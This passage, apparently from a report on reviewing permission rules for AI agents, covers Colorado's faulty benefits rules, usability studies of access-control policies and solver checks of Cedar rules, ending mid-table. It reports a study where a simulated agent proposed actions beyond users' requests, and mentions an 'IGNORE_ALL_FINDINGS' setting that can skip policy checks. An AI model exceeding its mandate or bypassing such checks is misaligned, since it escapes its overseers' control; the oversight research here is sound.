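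Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second and the driver stays above the limit for ten minutes. With the same speed limit and the same readings, counting each reading gives 600 tickets, while counting each unbroken run gives one. If the driver slows to within the limit for one second halfway through, the second method gives two tickets. Under manual enforcement, hardly anyone needed to ask what counts as one offence, because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading and stops the car.

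The bank's limit of three refund attempts an hour raises the same kind of question, because an agent might resubmit a failed refund within seconds, which human staff would rarely do.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Longer laws add another difficulty, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, illustrate with Section 121 of the US tax code. It lets people who sell their main home keep some of the profit untaxed. The general rule comes first, and later paragraphs change it. Take a married couple who owned and lived in their home for three years, file a joint tax return and sell at a gain of $400,000. They also used the exemption on another home 18 months ago. The answer depends on how far the programmer reads:

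| Last paragraph the programmer takes into account | Untaxed gain |
|---|---|
| The general rule | $400,000 |
| The usual cap of $250,000 | $250,000 |
| The cap of $500,000 for certain joint returns | $400,000 |
| The limit of one exempt sale every two years | None, unless a later exception applies |

Lawyers expect the general case first and the special cases after it, but many programs test the most specific case first. In Cedar, a forbid always overrides a permit, so an exception to a prohibition has to go inside the forbid, as an "unless", even if the written policy puts it two pages later. Whoever translates the policy has to find the exception and move it.

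Section 121 also leaves smaller details undefined. A seller must have lived in the home for periods adding up to two years. Catala, the programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for law, measures durations in days, so the encoder has to decide how many days count as two years. Someone who lived there for exactly 730 days qualifies if the encoder chooses 730, but not if the encoder chooses 731 to allow for a leap year.

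### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado provides a real example of how encoders turned law into code. In September 2004, the state switched on the Colorado Benefits Management System, which replaced six older programs and determined who received food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other aid. Its structure resembled that of a policy engine with permission rules. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables, which match conditions to results, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them.

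The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), used the state's own notes on its corrections and found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. That is a count and not an error rate, because it comes without the total number of rules. The examples show how the code departed from the law:

| What the law provided | What the coded rule did |
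|---|---|
| Medicaid for certain patients with breast or cervical cancer, without the income and asset limits in the code | Denied it to patients who exceeded those limits |
| Medicaid for pregnant women | Denied it to some because they were "not in an approved facility" |
| Food stamps despite a drug conviction, unless the court found misuse of food stamps | Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems |
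| Telephone charges count as a household expense | Ignored phone bills |
| College students need 20 hours of work a week to get food stamps | Gave food stamps to students who worked less |

Most of these errors resemble those in the tests of language models. The student rule lost a condition, and the drug rule lost its "unless" clause. In the two Medicaid rules, somebody added a condition that the law didn't contain. No language model was involved, and none of the five rules required subtle interpretation. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) found that wrong rules in benefits systems of this period more often came from mistakes or inattention.

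Citron partly blames programmers, who interpret a policy as they encode it but usually aren't experts in benefits law. People who know both fields are rare and expensive. A Deloitte review counted 175 defects in Colorado's Medicaid rules in 2005 and traced some of the wrong rules to programmers who had misread the policy. Officials can also be responsible. When a policy is vague or contradicts itself, front-line staff develop their own version of it, which a programmer may then encode instead of the official one.

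Other states had similar trouble. California's system denied Medicaid to foster children, and Texas's made the wrong decision on food stamps in four of six test cases. Florida law let relatives who look after a child apply for benefits on the child's behalf, but in 2005 the online form, the only way to apply, had no option for them. An approver could have read every eligibility rule and found them all correct, because the mistake was in the form's menu of applicant types. A tool schema can cause the same problem for an agent if it has no way to record a fact that the policy depends on.

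### Why approval didn't stop it

The heads of two Colorado state departments had plenty of warning before they recommended launching the benefits system, which contained wrong rules. Both were senior managers without a background in software. *Colorado Benefits Management System* (McCubbrey and Fukami, 2005) reconstructs their decision.

The federal government had required an independent firm to verify the project, and the state hired Maximus. Maximus's final report, in January 2004, warned that the state struggled to manage the decision tables and that many defects appeared as soon as users began testing them. Maximus complained that nobody had acted on its findings in time. Its contract then ran out eight months before the launch, and the state didn't find the money to extend it.

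Colorado's counties, whose staff would use the system, asked for a three-month trial. The project cut this to six weeks, and the decision tables were still incomplete when the trial began. A second trial lasted two weeks, ended in early August 2004, and used two sets of made-up cases. The system got 94% right in the set the state had written and 63% in the set planned for the county pilot.

McCubbrey and Fukami don't explain the difference, but state employees wrote both the decision tables and their own tests, so the tests may have shared the tables' mistakes, as Prose2Policy's tests can. County staff dealt with applicants every day and would have known which unusual cases to try. A bank runs the same risk if it lets the engineer supply all the test requests for its refund rules.

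On 13 August the directors of four county departments wrote to the two officials. They pointed out that the state had promised not to launch until accuracy reached 98% to 99%, and that more than 107 serious problems remained. Even at 98%, about 12,000 of the system's 596,000 clients could have received a wrong decision. EDS thought the counties were just afraid of change.

Fukami and McCubbrey (2006) report in *Colorado Benefits Management System (B)* that the two officials replied that they couldn't ask the legislature for more money, which left only the choice to launch or abandon the project. The governor ordered the launch for 1 September. The state had a plan to go back to the old programs within 60 days if things went badly, but never used it.

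The counties had the expertise and test results to mount what American bank supervisors call an "effective challenge", but they had no power to stop the launch. The two officials had that power, but postponing would have been expensive and embarrassing for them. A compliance officer who can only comment on an agent's rules is in much the same position as the counties, however well they understand the rules. An accuracy threshold does little good if the people who agreed to it can drop it about two weeks before the launch.

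### How the wrong rules survived

Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before they became final, but they caught far too few errors. Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer and look less hard for evidence against it, even when they suspect a malfunction. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so a caseworker who doubted a result couldn't trace it. A policy engine that logs every decision at least avoids that problem.

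People did notice some of the errors. The *Denver Post* reported in May 2005 that the system was wrongly cutting off women with breast or cervical cancer, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007. Caseworkers entered false data to make the faulty rules produce correct results, and by July 2006 the official instructions for working around the system ran to 5,943 pages. The state measured its progress partly by how many help-desk requests it had closed. County staff told Fukami and McCubbrey that closing a request didn't mean the problem was solved, and that many of them had stopped sending requests.

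Citron reports that the state auditor found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases sampled. Newspapers put improper payments at nearly $90 million for a year, but that figure included fraud, so the coded rules can't have caused all of them.

A later check had much better results. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control* describes a review of 234 cases in which the system had refused or ended health coverage between March 2006 and February 2007. The reviewers attributed one wrong decision to the system and 22 others to data entry. Some caseworkers, for example, had recorded that a person was paid twice a month instead of every two weeks. That leaves out two pay cheques a year, so the system applies a correct rule to the wrong income.

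The wrong cancer rule was in force for the whole period and the review didn't report it, so the review doesn't show that the rules were nearly all right by then. Random samples are good at finding common errors but often miss errors in rules that affect few people. If a wrong rule affects one case in a thousand, a sample of 234 has only about a 21% chance of including such a case. To find it, a reviewer would have to pick cases rule by rule, so that each rule decides at least a few of them.

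Fifteen years after the launch, the inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG (2019), still found system and coding errors in Colorado's eligibility decisions, though the state said it had already corrected them. After Congress changed the rules for food stamps and Medicaid in 2025, Colorado decided to lead the system's development itself instead of depending on vendors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). That may make changes faster, but it won't by itself make the rules correct, since state employees also wrote the original decision tables.

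### Lawyers beside programmers

Merigoux and colleagues think the trouble starts with how agencies divide the work. In French administrations, lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute. People the researchers interviewed at one large administration said that the specification was often unclear and that programmers spent hours on the phone with lawyers. Lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

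Lawyers and programmers using Catala work from the same file, which contains each paragraph of the law followed directly by its code. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches and raises objections. The language has built-in support for a general case with exceptions, so the code can follow the order of the statute. Lawyers also helped choose the keywords. When someone runs a test case, Catala can list the passages of law that led to the result.

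The method is slow, but it finds errors. In four two-hour sessions, programmers and tax lawyers encoded only about 15% of Section 121, because they stopped to consider every situation that could arise. The team also encoded all of France's family benefits, which are governed by 27 articles of law and several executive orders, and compared the results with the government's online calculator. They found no differences, but when they read the calculator's source code, they discovered that it applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories, whom the law exempts.

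It is less clear what lawyers can verify in such a file. Merigoux and colleagues showed the Catala version of Section 121 to 18 French law students with no programming experience. The students heard a 30-minute talk about the project and a 15-minute briefing on the law, read the code for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. They then questioned the researchers for 15 minutes and answered the questionnaire again. One question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says.

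The researchers had planted a mistake in the code by reversing one comparison sign, so that "at most" became "at least". After the discussion, seven students said they could certify the code, and two of them had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues call this "very encouraging" after so little training, and it is impressive that anyone found it. But the other five matter more to an approver, because they were ready to vouch for code that did the opposite of the law at one point, even with the law printed beside it.

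The study was small and informal by the paper's own account, and the students were reading a foreign tax law, whereas compliance staff would know their own policy far better. Still, answers across the questionnaire became noticeably more positive after 15 minutes with the people who had written the language. Such a conversation can improve understanding, but it can also raise confidence without helping anyone find the error. A bank could test for this by planting its own mistake in a copy of the refund rules before a review session.

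### A bank can change its own policy

A refund policy is much shorter than benefits law, and fewer people argue over it. Colorado had to apply rules from Congress, federal agencies and its own legislature, and couldn't rewrite them when they proved hard to encode. A bank can rewrite its own policy, so if an engineer asks whether the $50,000 cap applies to each account or to all of them together, the policy's owner can decide that afternoon and correct the sentence.

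Citron reports that technical staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A bank might likewise drop a sensible exception because it can't be written in Cedar or Dogwood. Compliance staff should make that decision knowingly, and the record should give the reason.

Wrong refund rules may also be harder to notice than wrong benefits rules. Colorado's clients went to the newspapers and to court when they lost food or medical care, but customers are unlikely to complain about a refund that is too generous. A benefits system that waits for a caseworker leaves more time to object than an agent that pays at once.

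Some agencies now want language models to do this work. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) mentions a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. This claim is not a test result. Colorado's programmers at least left decision tables that others could inspect and correct. If a model learns the rules without writing them down in such a form, an approver has nothing to compare with the law.

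Because a refund policy is short, a bank could also take a precaution that would have been a lot of work for Colorado. Two engineers could encode the policy without seeing each other's work, then run the same few hundred requests through both versions. Wherever the decisions differ, one of the engineers has made a mistake or the policy's wording allows two readings. The compliance officer can say which decision is right without reading either version. The comparison would miss any mistake or choice that both engineers made the same way.

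## Experiments on how people read and change permissions

When two engineers encode the same policy, a compliance officer can compare the resulting decisions and never read the code. Two AWS scientists think that reading it is realistic too. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, published in May 2026, they write that auditors without a technical background can understand the following Cedar rule. The names are shortened here, and the condition about the customer is in words:

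```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ApplyBulkDiscount", resource)
when { the customer is Platinum && context.input.orderQuantity >= 50 }
unless { context.input.productTypes
         .containsAny(["limited_edition", "seasonal_specials"]) };
```

In their English version, platinum customers get a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited-edition and seasonal products.

The scientists report no test of this claim, and nobody else seems to have published one. A test would be worthwhile because an auditor could read every word of the English version correctly and still predict the wrong decision. Suppose a platinum customer orders 60 ordinary items and one seasonal item. The English version suggests that the 60 items still get the discount, but the code refuses the discount for the whole order because `containsAny` is true if even one product is on the list.

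The same post gives a reason to doubt that people can judge such rules by reading them. The scientists add a condition to an "unless" clause, which appears to tighten the rule but actually loosens it. The old clause withheld the discount from any order containing a limited-edition product. The new one withholds it only if the order also exceeds 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The scientists recommend using software to spot such changes.

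Claims of this kind often go untested. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy made a similar one for Rego. *Cedar* (2024), which describes the language of that name, compares the readability of several rule languages, but the comparison is the designers' own judgment. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic, a mathematical notation for time and order, easy for people to interpret. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

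The nearest evidence therefore comes from experiments with other kinds of permissions and other notations.

### When a ban beats every exception

In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) studied what people do when two rules conflict. They recruited 54 science, engineering or mathematics students who used computers every day but had never worked as system administrators. Each student played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server and had to change who could open which files.

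The researchers compared two ways of settling conflicts between rules. Under the Windows method, if one rule allows a person to open a file and another denies access to that person's group, the denial applies. Under the researchers' method, the more specific rule applies, so a rule about one person overrides a rule about a group. If neither rule is more specific, the denial applies.

In the "Jana" task, a teaching assistant called Jana can't edit a handout, and the participant has to give her access. Jana belongs to two groups, one with access to the file and one that is denied access by a rule. The obvious solution, adding a rule that allows Jana to edit the file, fails under the Windows method because the group's denial overrides it. The participant instead has to change the group's rule, which may open the file to other people, or remove Jana from the group, which may affect her access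 to other files. Under the researchers' method, the rule allowing Jana to edit the file works at once.

There were three groups of 18 students. Two used a display called the Expandable Grid, and one used the ordinary Windows screens. The table gives the share who completed the tasks correctly:

| Method and display | All six conflict tasks | Jana | Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule wins, grid | 70.4% | 89% | 50% |
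| Windows method, grid | 41.7% | 11% | 88% |
| Windows method, Windows screens | 33.3% | 44% | 78% |

In the Jana task, this means 16, 2 and 8 students out of 18. Another task was harder still under the Windows method, where only one of 36 students got it right. Moving a singer called Charles into the alumni group cancelled some of his own permissions, which he was supposed to keep.

Cedar is stricter than Windows, which lets a rule about one file override a denial for the folder that contains it. In Cedar, a matching forbid overrides any permit, however specific. Suppose the bank decides that one corporate customer may have refunds of up to $1,000 without a supervisor's approval. An engineer adds a permit for that customer, and the approver reads and signs it. An $800 refund to the customer still fails because it matches the forbid on refunds above $500, so the engineer has to put the exception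 in the forbid itself.

A blocked refund costs the bank little. But if the customer keeps complaining, somebody may remove the forbid rule altogether, which might cost more because it would lift the limit for everyone. Reeder and colleagues note that people who can't set the policy they want may settle for one that is too permissive.

The "Kent" task shows why a designer might still choose Cedar's method. Kent has lost his job as a teaching assistant and should no longer see the gradebook, but his personal rules still allow it. Under the Windows method, the participant only has to move him to the students' group, whose denial overrides his old permissions. Under the researchers' method, his old permissions remain until somebody removes them, and only half the participants completed the task. A mistake here lets someone see the gradebook who shouldn't, while a mistake in the Jana task usually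 keeps out someone who should have access. If an agent pays out money, a bank would normally rather it block a valid payment by mistake than make an invalid one.

The overall scores count both kinds of mistake equally. They also depend on which six tasks the researchers chose, and the researchers had no data on how often each situation occurs in practice. The experiment shows that people can easily misjudge what a new exception will do, but because of these limits it doesn't show that Cedar's designers chose badly.

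Approvers might do better than these students because somebody can tell them how Cedar works. The experimenter warned the students that the rules combine, but didn't explain how. A compliance officer who has learned that a forbid overrides any permit would at least know to look for one. But the students could change a permission and see the effect, whereas an approver often has only the text.

### Showing the result instead of the rules

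The Expandable Grid lists people and groups along the top and files down the side. Each square is green if that person can open that file once all the rules are combined, and red if not. In Windows, the same information was three clicks away, and many participants wrongly assumed they had finished the task.

Two of the groups used the same method with different displays, so their scores suggest how much the grid helped. Overall accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with the grid, but Reeder and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference. On the Jana task, students with the grid did worse. When they clicked Jana's red square to allow access, it stayed red. They may have done worse because the grid showed that she was blocked but didn't make it easy to remove the cause.

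A grid suits files because each person either can or can't open each one. But a single green or red square can't show that an agent may refund $300 on its own and needs a supervisor's approval to refund $800. An approver would need a display that also shows amounts, times and earlier calls.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested another way of showing the result. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates which files or other resources a set of rules gives access to. A language model then shortens the description, and the tool rejects the short version if it differs too much from the calculated one.

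In the experiment, 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers with moderate experience of AWS acted as security auditors. They first answered questions by reading rules in AWS's older permission language, which combines rules the same way as Cedar. They then answered the same questions using the tool's summary.

In one task, a broad rule that gave access to every storage folder sat among several narrow ones. In the other, participants compared old and new versions of a set of rules. The two versions looked different but allowed exactly the same access.

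| Question | Correct from the rules | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What do the rules give access to? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name something they open outside one folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What access does the new version add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What access does it remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

More than half the participants saw changes in access where there were none. An approver who receives a monthly list of edited lines could make the same mistake, because an edit can look important without changing access. AWS's example of the "unless" clause shows that a reader can also miss a real change.

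Everyone used the summary second, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that a second look alone would have produced at most 33 correct answers to the first question. That estimate is based on few people, but the gains are so large that the summary very probably helped.

The summary still looks like code. For a musician's files, it might read `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, meaning any music or lyrics file for album A1. A software engineer can read this, but many compliance officers would need it translated into English. The tested version also described only which resources the rules give access to, not amounts or times.

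An approver who asks a chatbot what the rules do may get an unreliable answer. In the same paper, language models explained rules fluently, but the best reasoning model predicted only 68% of decisions on test requests correctly. Half of the requests should have been allowed and half refused, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but a clear explanation is still no evidence that the model has interpreted the rule correctly.

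Diagrams had a weaker effect. In *VisABAC*, Morisset and Sanchez drew each policy as nested circles, coloured by the decision each part produced. Their 32 participants, mostly computer science undergraduates, had to change facts about a request until the policy gave a particular decision, such as "deny". Half saw the diagram next to the text.

Those with the diagram were somewhat faster on average, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. About three in four said the diagram made them more confident, but they were no more accurate, as each group gave eight wrong answers out of 384. Both groups could try out a request as often as they liked before submitting an answer, which probably explains why so few answers were wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about people who have to predict a decision without trying it.

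### Icons, plain English and templates

Phone and web applications have long asked users to approve permissions. Tam, Reeder and Schechter, in *I’m Allowing What?*, showed 33 Facebook users 17 ways of describing what an application could do with their accounts. In some trials the description disappeared after a few seconds, and participants then had to say whether it had mentioned a particular permission. In others they saw the question first and searched the description for the answer.

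When people had to remember what they had read, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. Icons made searching faster, and 17 of the 33 participants said they would prefer them for real decisions. Nobody chose paragraphs or outlines. A bank that chose its approval screen by staff preference might therefore get one that is pleasant to use but no better at preventing mistakes.

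Two other results are more useful for an approver's summary. People remembered more when the description listed an action followed by everything it applied to ("change: photos, notes, events") than when it listed each item followed by the actions. In the shorter trials, the scores correspond to roughly 77% correct with the action first and 70% with the item first. The questions also put the action first, which may have contributed to the difference. Accuracy fell as the number of permissions grew, and people did much worse when they had to remember both the item and what the application could do with it. A summary of a few hundred refund rules would be far harder for readers than these descriptions, which covered three to five items.

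Simpler wording can help professionals too. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a test in which 105 American lawyers read contract excerpts in legal language and in plain English. They understood the plain versions better and preferred them. The lawyers are probably the participants in these experiments most like compliance staff, but they were reading contracts rather than permission rules. Plain wording would help with the written policy and the back-translations, but might not help with the rules themselves.

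A user study of SPARCLE, a tool for writing a company's privacy rules in English or building them from lists, found that people writing rules needed help grouping similar items, using the same term for the same thing, and avoiding conflicting rules. The tool also needed to make clear how a rule was built and what happened by default. If the bank's compliance team writes "refund" in one paragraph of the policy and "reimbursement" in another, an engineer may apply the $500 limit to only one of them. Someone who doesn't know about default deny may add a sentence banning an action that no rule allows anyway, or fail to notice that no rule permits an identity check.

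Templates deal with some of this by giving the writer blanks to fill in, such as "{Subject} can {Action} {Target}". Jayasundara and colleagues warn that a template may have no blank for something the writer needs. In their example, an administrator wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. With no place to enter the hours, the administrator may leave them out, and Bob can then use the computer all night. The rule would still be easy to read, so an approver would notice the omission only by checking the original request.

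### "After", "until" and "always"

Rules about time and order, such as the bank's 15-minute identity check, cause particular trouble. Nobody seems to have tested how people read such rules in Dogwood, but *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested a related notation called linear temporal logic. This notation uses expressions such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to describe what must happen at each step of a process.

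They gave students and researchers short formulas to put into English, and English sentences to turn into formulas. All of them had studied or used the notation before. The table shows how many answers were wrong:

| Who took part | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

Reading the formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for approvers. But the formulas were only a few words long, and even researchers who work with such notations misread about one in seven.

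The most common reading mistake, by the paper's counts, was misunderstanding "until". In this notation, "the red light is on until the green light is on" means that the green light will eventually come on. Many people thought the red light could stay on forever, which is a reasonable reading of the English sentence. When writing formulas, people most often forgot to include "always", so their formula covered one moment instead of the whole process.

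The word "after" caused a different problem. In the version of the notation the students had learned, `after` means "at the next step" and applies to a single statement. In English, "after" connects two events, and some students used the keyword that way. The software accepted their formulas but gave them a meaning the students did not intend. Greenman and colleagues later renamed the keyword to `next_state`, and their data suggest this helped. A keyword borrowed from English can be harder to use correctly than an unfamiliar one, because readers think they already know what it means.

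A compliance officer could misread "only after identity was verified within 15 minutes" in similar ways. One reader might think that the transfer has to be the very next action after the check. Another might think that one check is enough for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the agent verifies the caller at 10:00, files a dispute at 10:05, and asks to make transfers from the same account at 10:10 and 10:20, and no other rule blocks the transfers.

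| Reading of the rule | Transfer at 10:10 | Transfer at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: a check in the past 15 minutes | Allow | Deny |
| The transfer must directly follow the check | Deny | Deny |
| One check is enough | Allow | Allow |

Two questions are enough to tell these three readers apart. Asking them to explain the rule might not distinguish them, because all three could answer that the agent has to verify the caller first.

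The error rates may not apply to Dogwood. The formulas in the experiment describe events from a starting point onward, while Dogwood's conditions describe events up to the current call. A policy engine also applies its rules to every call, so an engineer can't forget to write "always", but a reader could still think a rule applies only once.

Siu and colleagues tested people who were less familiar with the subject. Only 13 of their 62 participants knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notations. The participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team's robots, and had to decide whether any plan that obeyed the rules would win. An approver similarly has to decide whether an agent that obeys its permission rules could still do something the bank doesn't want.

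On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. Each case had three possible answers, so random guessing would have got about 33% right. Participants earned extra money for correct answers, so they had a reason to try.

Some participants saw the rules sometimes as formulas and sometimes as indented English text or a decision tree. None of these formats made a significant difference. When each symbol is translated into English, the reader still has to imagine everything the rules allow. Back-translations may have the same limitation. They help an approver see that a condition is missing from one rule, but they don't show what the agent can do under all the rules together.

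The participants also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about rules that could lead to a loss. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so a bank couldn't rely on an approver's confidence to find the mistakes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were also often overconfident.

A short course may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on computer scientists trained in Z, another formal notation, which found that short courses helped them read the symbols but not interpret the rules correctly. Years of experience best predicted accuracy, and few compliance officers will spend years reading permission rules.

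### People without a software background and an AI agent

Researchers have also begun to test how people set permissions for agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do, and compared them with five commercial agents. They found large gaps in usability and transparency.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

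One group approved or refused each action. A language model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. These rules are much easier to read than rules written in Cedar.

Standing rules gave the least protection. People who used them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than those who decided every case and about 15 points less than the language model group. They saw fewer approval requests (10.9 on average instead of 18), but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

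The main reason seems to be that participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent asked for approval, and they often said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The three groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing rules made people less careful. It is still relevant to the bank because the bank's rule for refunds above $500 is also a kind of "ask". An approver who signs that rule is relying on the supervisor to refuse bad refunds. If supervisors approve nearly everything, the rule will give the bank little protection, even though the engine enforces it perfectly.

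Simple categories also require someone to decide which tools count as "deleting something" or "spending money", and people reading the rules don't see those decisions. In the experiment, Yan fixed these choices in advance and checked them. In a separate test, a language model sorted 100 unfamiliar, deliberately difficult tools by their descriptions. Its labels for what a tool does matched people's exactly for 69% of the tools, and its main label was acceptable for 90%. A person could fully understand "never delete anything" and still not know whether the rule covers a tool called `archive_and_purge`, so an approver offered rules in this form should ask for the list of tools in each category.

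### Which aids helped, and whom

The experiments can be grouped by whether the aid tested improved people's answers or only made the work faster or more pleasant. Their percentages shouldn't be used to rank the aids, because the experiments measured different things.

| Aid | Effect on accuracy | Other effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting specific rules override bans | Large gain overall, loss on the Kent task | None reported | 54 technical students, in three groups |
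| Grid of actual permissions | Small gain, no test reported | None reported | 36 of the same students |
| Calculated summary of the rules | Large gain on three of four questions | Less effort, and 88% preferred it | 41 graduate students and engineers |
| Circle diagram | No gain | More confidence, perhaps more speed | 32 people, mostly computer science students |
| Icons | No significant gain | Faster searching, most popular | 33 Facebook users |
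| Grouping permissions by action | Modest gain | No clear preference | The same 33 users |
| English in place of formulas about time | No significant gain | None reported | 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods |
| Plain English in contracts | Better understanding | Lawyers preferred it | 105 American lawyers |
| Standing rules for an agent | Fewer unwanted actions blocked | Fewer requests for approval | 113 people without a software background |

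The calculated summary probably helped so much because readers didn't have to combine the rules themselves, which is the hardest part of the work. They still had to do this with the icons, the diagram and the English versions of formulas. A bank choosing between a nicer display of its Cedar rules and a list of what the agent can do should therefore choose the list, although nobody has tested such a list on compliance staff.

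Compliance officers might do better or worse than these participants. They know their own policy, so they might notice that a $5,000 refund makes no sense when a student would miss it. But most of the people who read or changed actual rules had technical training, and many still got them wrong. The lawyers and the people supervising an agent were more like compliance staff, but neither group had to read any code.

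## Checking rules by proof, test cases and trial runs

The summaries that helped readers most in those experiments came from software that calculates what a set of rules allows. Similar software can answer an approver's questions about Cedar rules, with answers that hold for every possible request. Approvers can also write their own test cases, or ask the bank to try the rules on live requests without enforcing them. Approvers need to know what to ask, but they can do all of this without reading code.

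### How a solver covers every request

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free toolkit, released in June 2025, that turns Cedar rules into logical formulas. The toolkit passes these formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

Take the bank's two refund rules. Write a for the amount and s for "`supervisor_approved` is true". The engine allows a refund if the permit matches and the forbid doesn't:

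```
allowed  =  (a ≤ 2500)  ∧  ¬(a > 500 ∧ ¬s)
```

Suppose the approver asks whether a refund above $500 could ever go out without approval. The engineer adds that situation to the formula:

```
(a ≤ 2500)  ∧  ¬(a > 500 ∧ ¬s)  ∧  (a > 500 ∧ ¬s)
```

The last bracket requires what the middle one rules out, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This result holds for every amount, whereas a thousand test refunds would cover at most a thousand amounts. If the approver asks whether a refund above $2,000 could go out, the solver finds an example, such as $2,001 with approval.

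The approver only has to read the answer, which is either "no such request" or an example of one. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five such analyses never miss a request or report a false one, provided the solver works correctly. The proofs cover a model of the software. AWS runs a separate production version and tests it against the model every day.

The solver is therefore much less likely to give a wrong answer than to be given a badly chosen question. In the refund example, the proof shows that `supervisor_approved` must be true, but not that a supervisor set it to true.

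Dogwood's rules about past actions are a bigger problem. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support them, and that a rule set containing even one can't be formally analysed. Four of the retail bank's six rules depend on past actions.

An engineer might be able to recover part of the assurance, because Cedar receives the result of each condition about the past as a field. In principle, the solver could try every value of that field and prove that no refund above $2,500 goes out, whatever happened earlier. It could not prove that Dogwood fills in the field correctly.

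### Rules that never apply, always apply or cancel each other

A solver can also look for common mistakes without a question from the approver. AWS gives three examples in its post on choosing Cedar:

| The rules in words | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| Permit refunds of up to $1,000 if the customer's tier is Gold and the customer's tier is Platinum | The permit never applies, because a customer has only one tier |
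| Permit a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 items, or comes from a Platinum customer | The permit applies to every order |
| Permit refunds below $100 to Gold customers, and forbid refunds below $500 to Gold and Platinum customers | The forbid cancels the permit completely |

In the first example, the writer wrote "and" but meant "or". In the third, the solver can't determine which rule is wrong. Perhaps the writer meant to forbid refunds above $500, or perhaps somebody wanted to stop these refunds and left the old permit in the file. The approver would have to ask the business owner.

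These checks catch only extreme cases. If "fewer than 100" in the second example became "fewer than 99", an ordinary customer who ordered exactly 99 items would get no discount, so the permit would no longer apply to every order. The check would then find nothing, although the rule would be almost as loose as before. The check would also accept a refund limit of $25,000 when the policy's limit is $2,500.

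Even so, these checks find real problems. Torlak tried a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published, with 57 rules in all. It reported two likely mistakes in each of three applications, such as a permit that had no effect because another already covered the same requests. A bank's engineers will probably make such mistakes too. The slowest application took seven seconds to check.

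AWS runs checks of this kind when an engineer attaches rules to a gateway, and the operation fails if the checks find an error. Engineers may be able to bypass them, though. A sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* contains the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, whose name suggests that it allows a rule through whatever the checks find. An approver can ask for the list of findings and the engineer's answer to each.

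Compliance staff can also directly read the list of tools that AWS's gateway returns when an agent requests it. The list leaves out tools that the current rules would always block. If it includes a wire-transfer tool but the written policy doesn't let the agent make wire transfers, the approver should ask which rule permits them.

### What a change to the rules allows

Approvers who receive rule changes every month probably benefit most from a comparison of the old and new versions. AWS's discount example shows how it works. Write q for the number of items and L for "the order contains a limited-edition product". The engineer adds a condition to the "unless" clause:

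```
old  =  (q ≥ 50)  ∧  ¬L
new  =  (q ≥ 50)  ∧  ¬(L ∧ q > 200)
```

The solver looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one didn't:

```
new  ∧  ¬old  =  (q ≥ 50)  ∧  L  ∧  (q ≤ 200)
```

So the change allows a discount on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items:

| Limited-edition items ordered | Discount before | Discount after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Block | Block |
| 73 | Block | Allow |
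| 200 | Block | Allow |
| 201 | Block | Block |

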